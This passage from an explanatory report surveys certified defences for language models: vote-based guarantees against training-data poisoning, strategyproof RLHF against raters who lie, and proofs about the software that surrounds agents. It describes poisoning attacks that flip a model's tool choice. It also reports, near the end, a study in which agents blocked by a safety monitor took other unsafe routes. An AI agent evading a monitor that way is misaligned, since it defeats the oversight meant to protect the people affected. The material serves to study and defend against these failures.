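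Suppose 14 of 20 models vote for "refund", four for "transfer" and two for "delete". An attacker has to change at least five votes to bring "transfer" level with "refund", and at least six to do the same for "delete". Ghitu and Wicker use "stability" for protection against any change in the output and "validity" for protection against a particular harmful output. Validity can hold under more poisoning than stability, as it does here if "delete" is the harmful output.

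The largest test used a small model trained to choose among 150 software tools, with 50,000 examples split into 500 shards. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. But the system chose the right tool only 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning, so a certified choice can still be wrong. Each response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single graphics processor, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

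For ordinary text, the guarantees cover only a few words. With 20 shards, the best voting method could guarantee that about the first eight tokens would stay the same if one example were poisoned, and about one token if nine were. The certificates do not cover malicious prompts or poisoning of the data used to train the original model, which all the shards share.

People who legitimately provide training data can also distort the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on human raters' choices between possible answers, and a rater may misreport a preference to influence the model. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study strategyproof methods, under which no rater can gain by lying.

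For example, five raters might score a trait, which the model adopts if the average score is above zero. If four give it +1 and one gives it −1, the average is 0.6. If the fifth rater claims −10 instead, the average falls to −1.2 and the model drops the trait. The median is +1 in both cases.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with k raters, a fully strategyproof method, in which no rater can gain by lying, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

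Their own method is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences with a margin of error, takes the median for each feature of the answers, and picks the policy with the best worst-case score within those margins. The bound on what a rater can gain by lying halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but one part of the error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

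The theorems assume that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that a policy can adjust each feature independently. A median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. If three raters score a trait +1 and two score it −10, the median is +1 but the average is −3.4. The proof relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows, which would not happen in a population split 60 to 40 between these two scores.

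### Verifying the surroundings or defining the requirement

Some researchers hope to prove properties of the software around a model instead of the model. For example, they could prove that a payment program refuses any transfer above £500 without a person's approval, whatever the model writes. ARIA's original gatekeeper idea was similar, and developers already enforce formal rules on agents' tool calls at run time. Even a simple check can help. The machining planner trained on 1% of the parts gives a correctly ordered plan for practically every part when it draws ten plans with reduced randomness and a program keeps one that passes the order check.

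Others think the real obstacle is the missing specification, and the same experiment also supports their view. The ten plans included the correct one for only 56% of parts, so the rule about order doesn't cover most of what makes a plan right.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of a requirement in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language. In a study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents then took different unsafe routes. In most settings, the agents finished fewer than one task in 20 without a mistake or a safety violation. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main claims as very weak because each claim rests on one or two studies.

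Proofs about the surrounding software are most convincing when the harm is an action that a program can recognise, such as making a payment or deleting a file. They offer much less protection against bad medical advice, where the harm depends on what the text means. Faster computers could tighten the bounds on harmful answers, but someone would still have to decide whether a list of three forbidden words is the right definition of harm.
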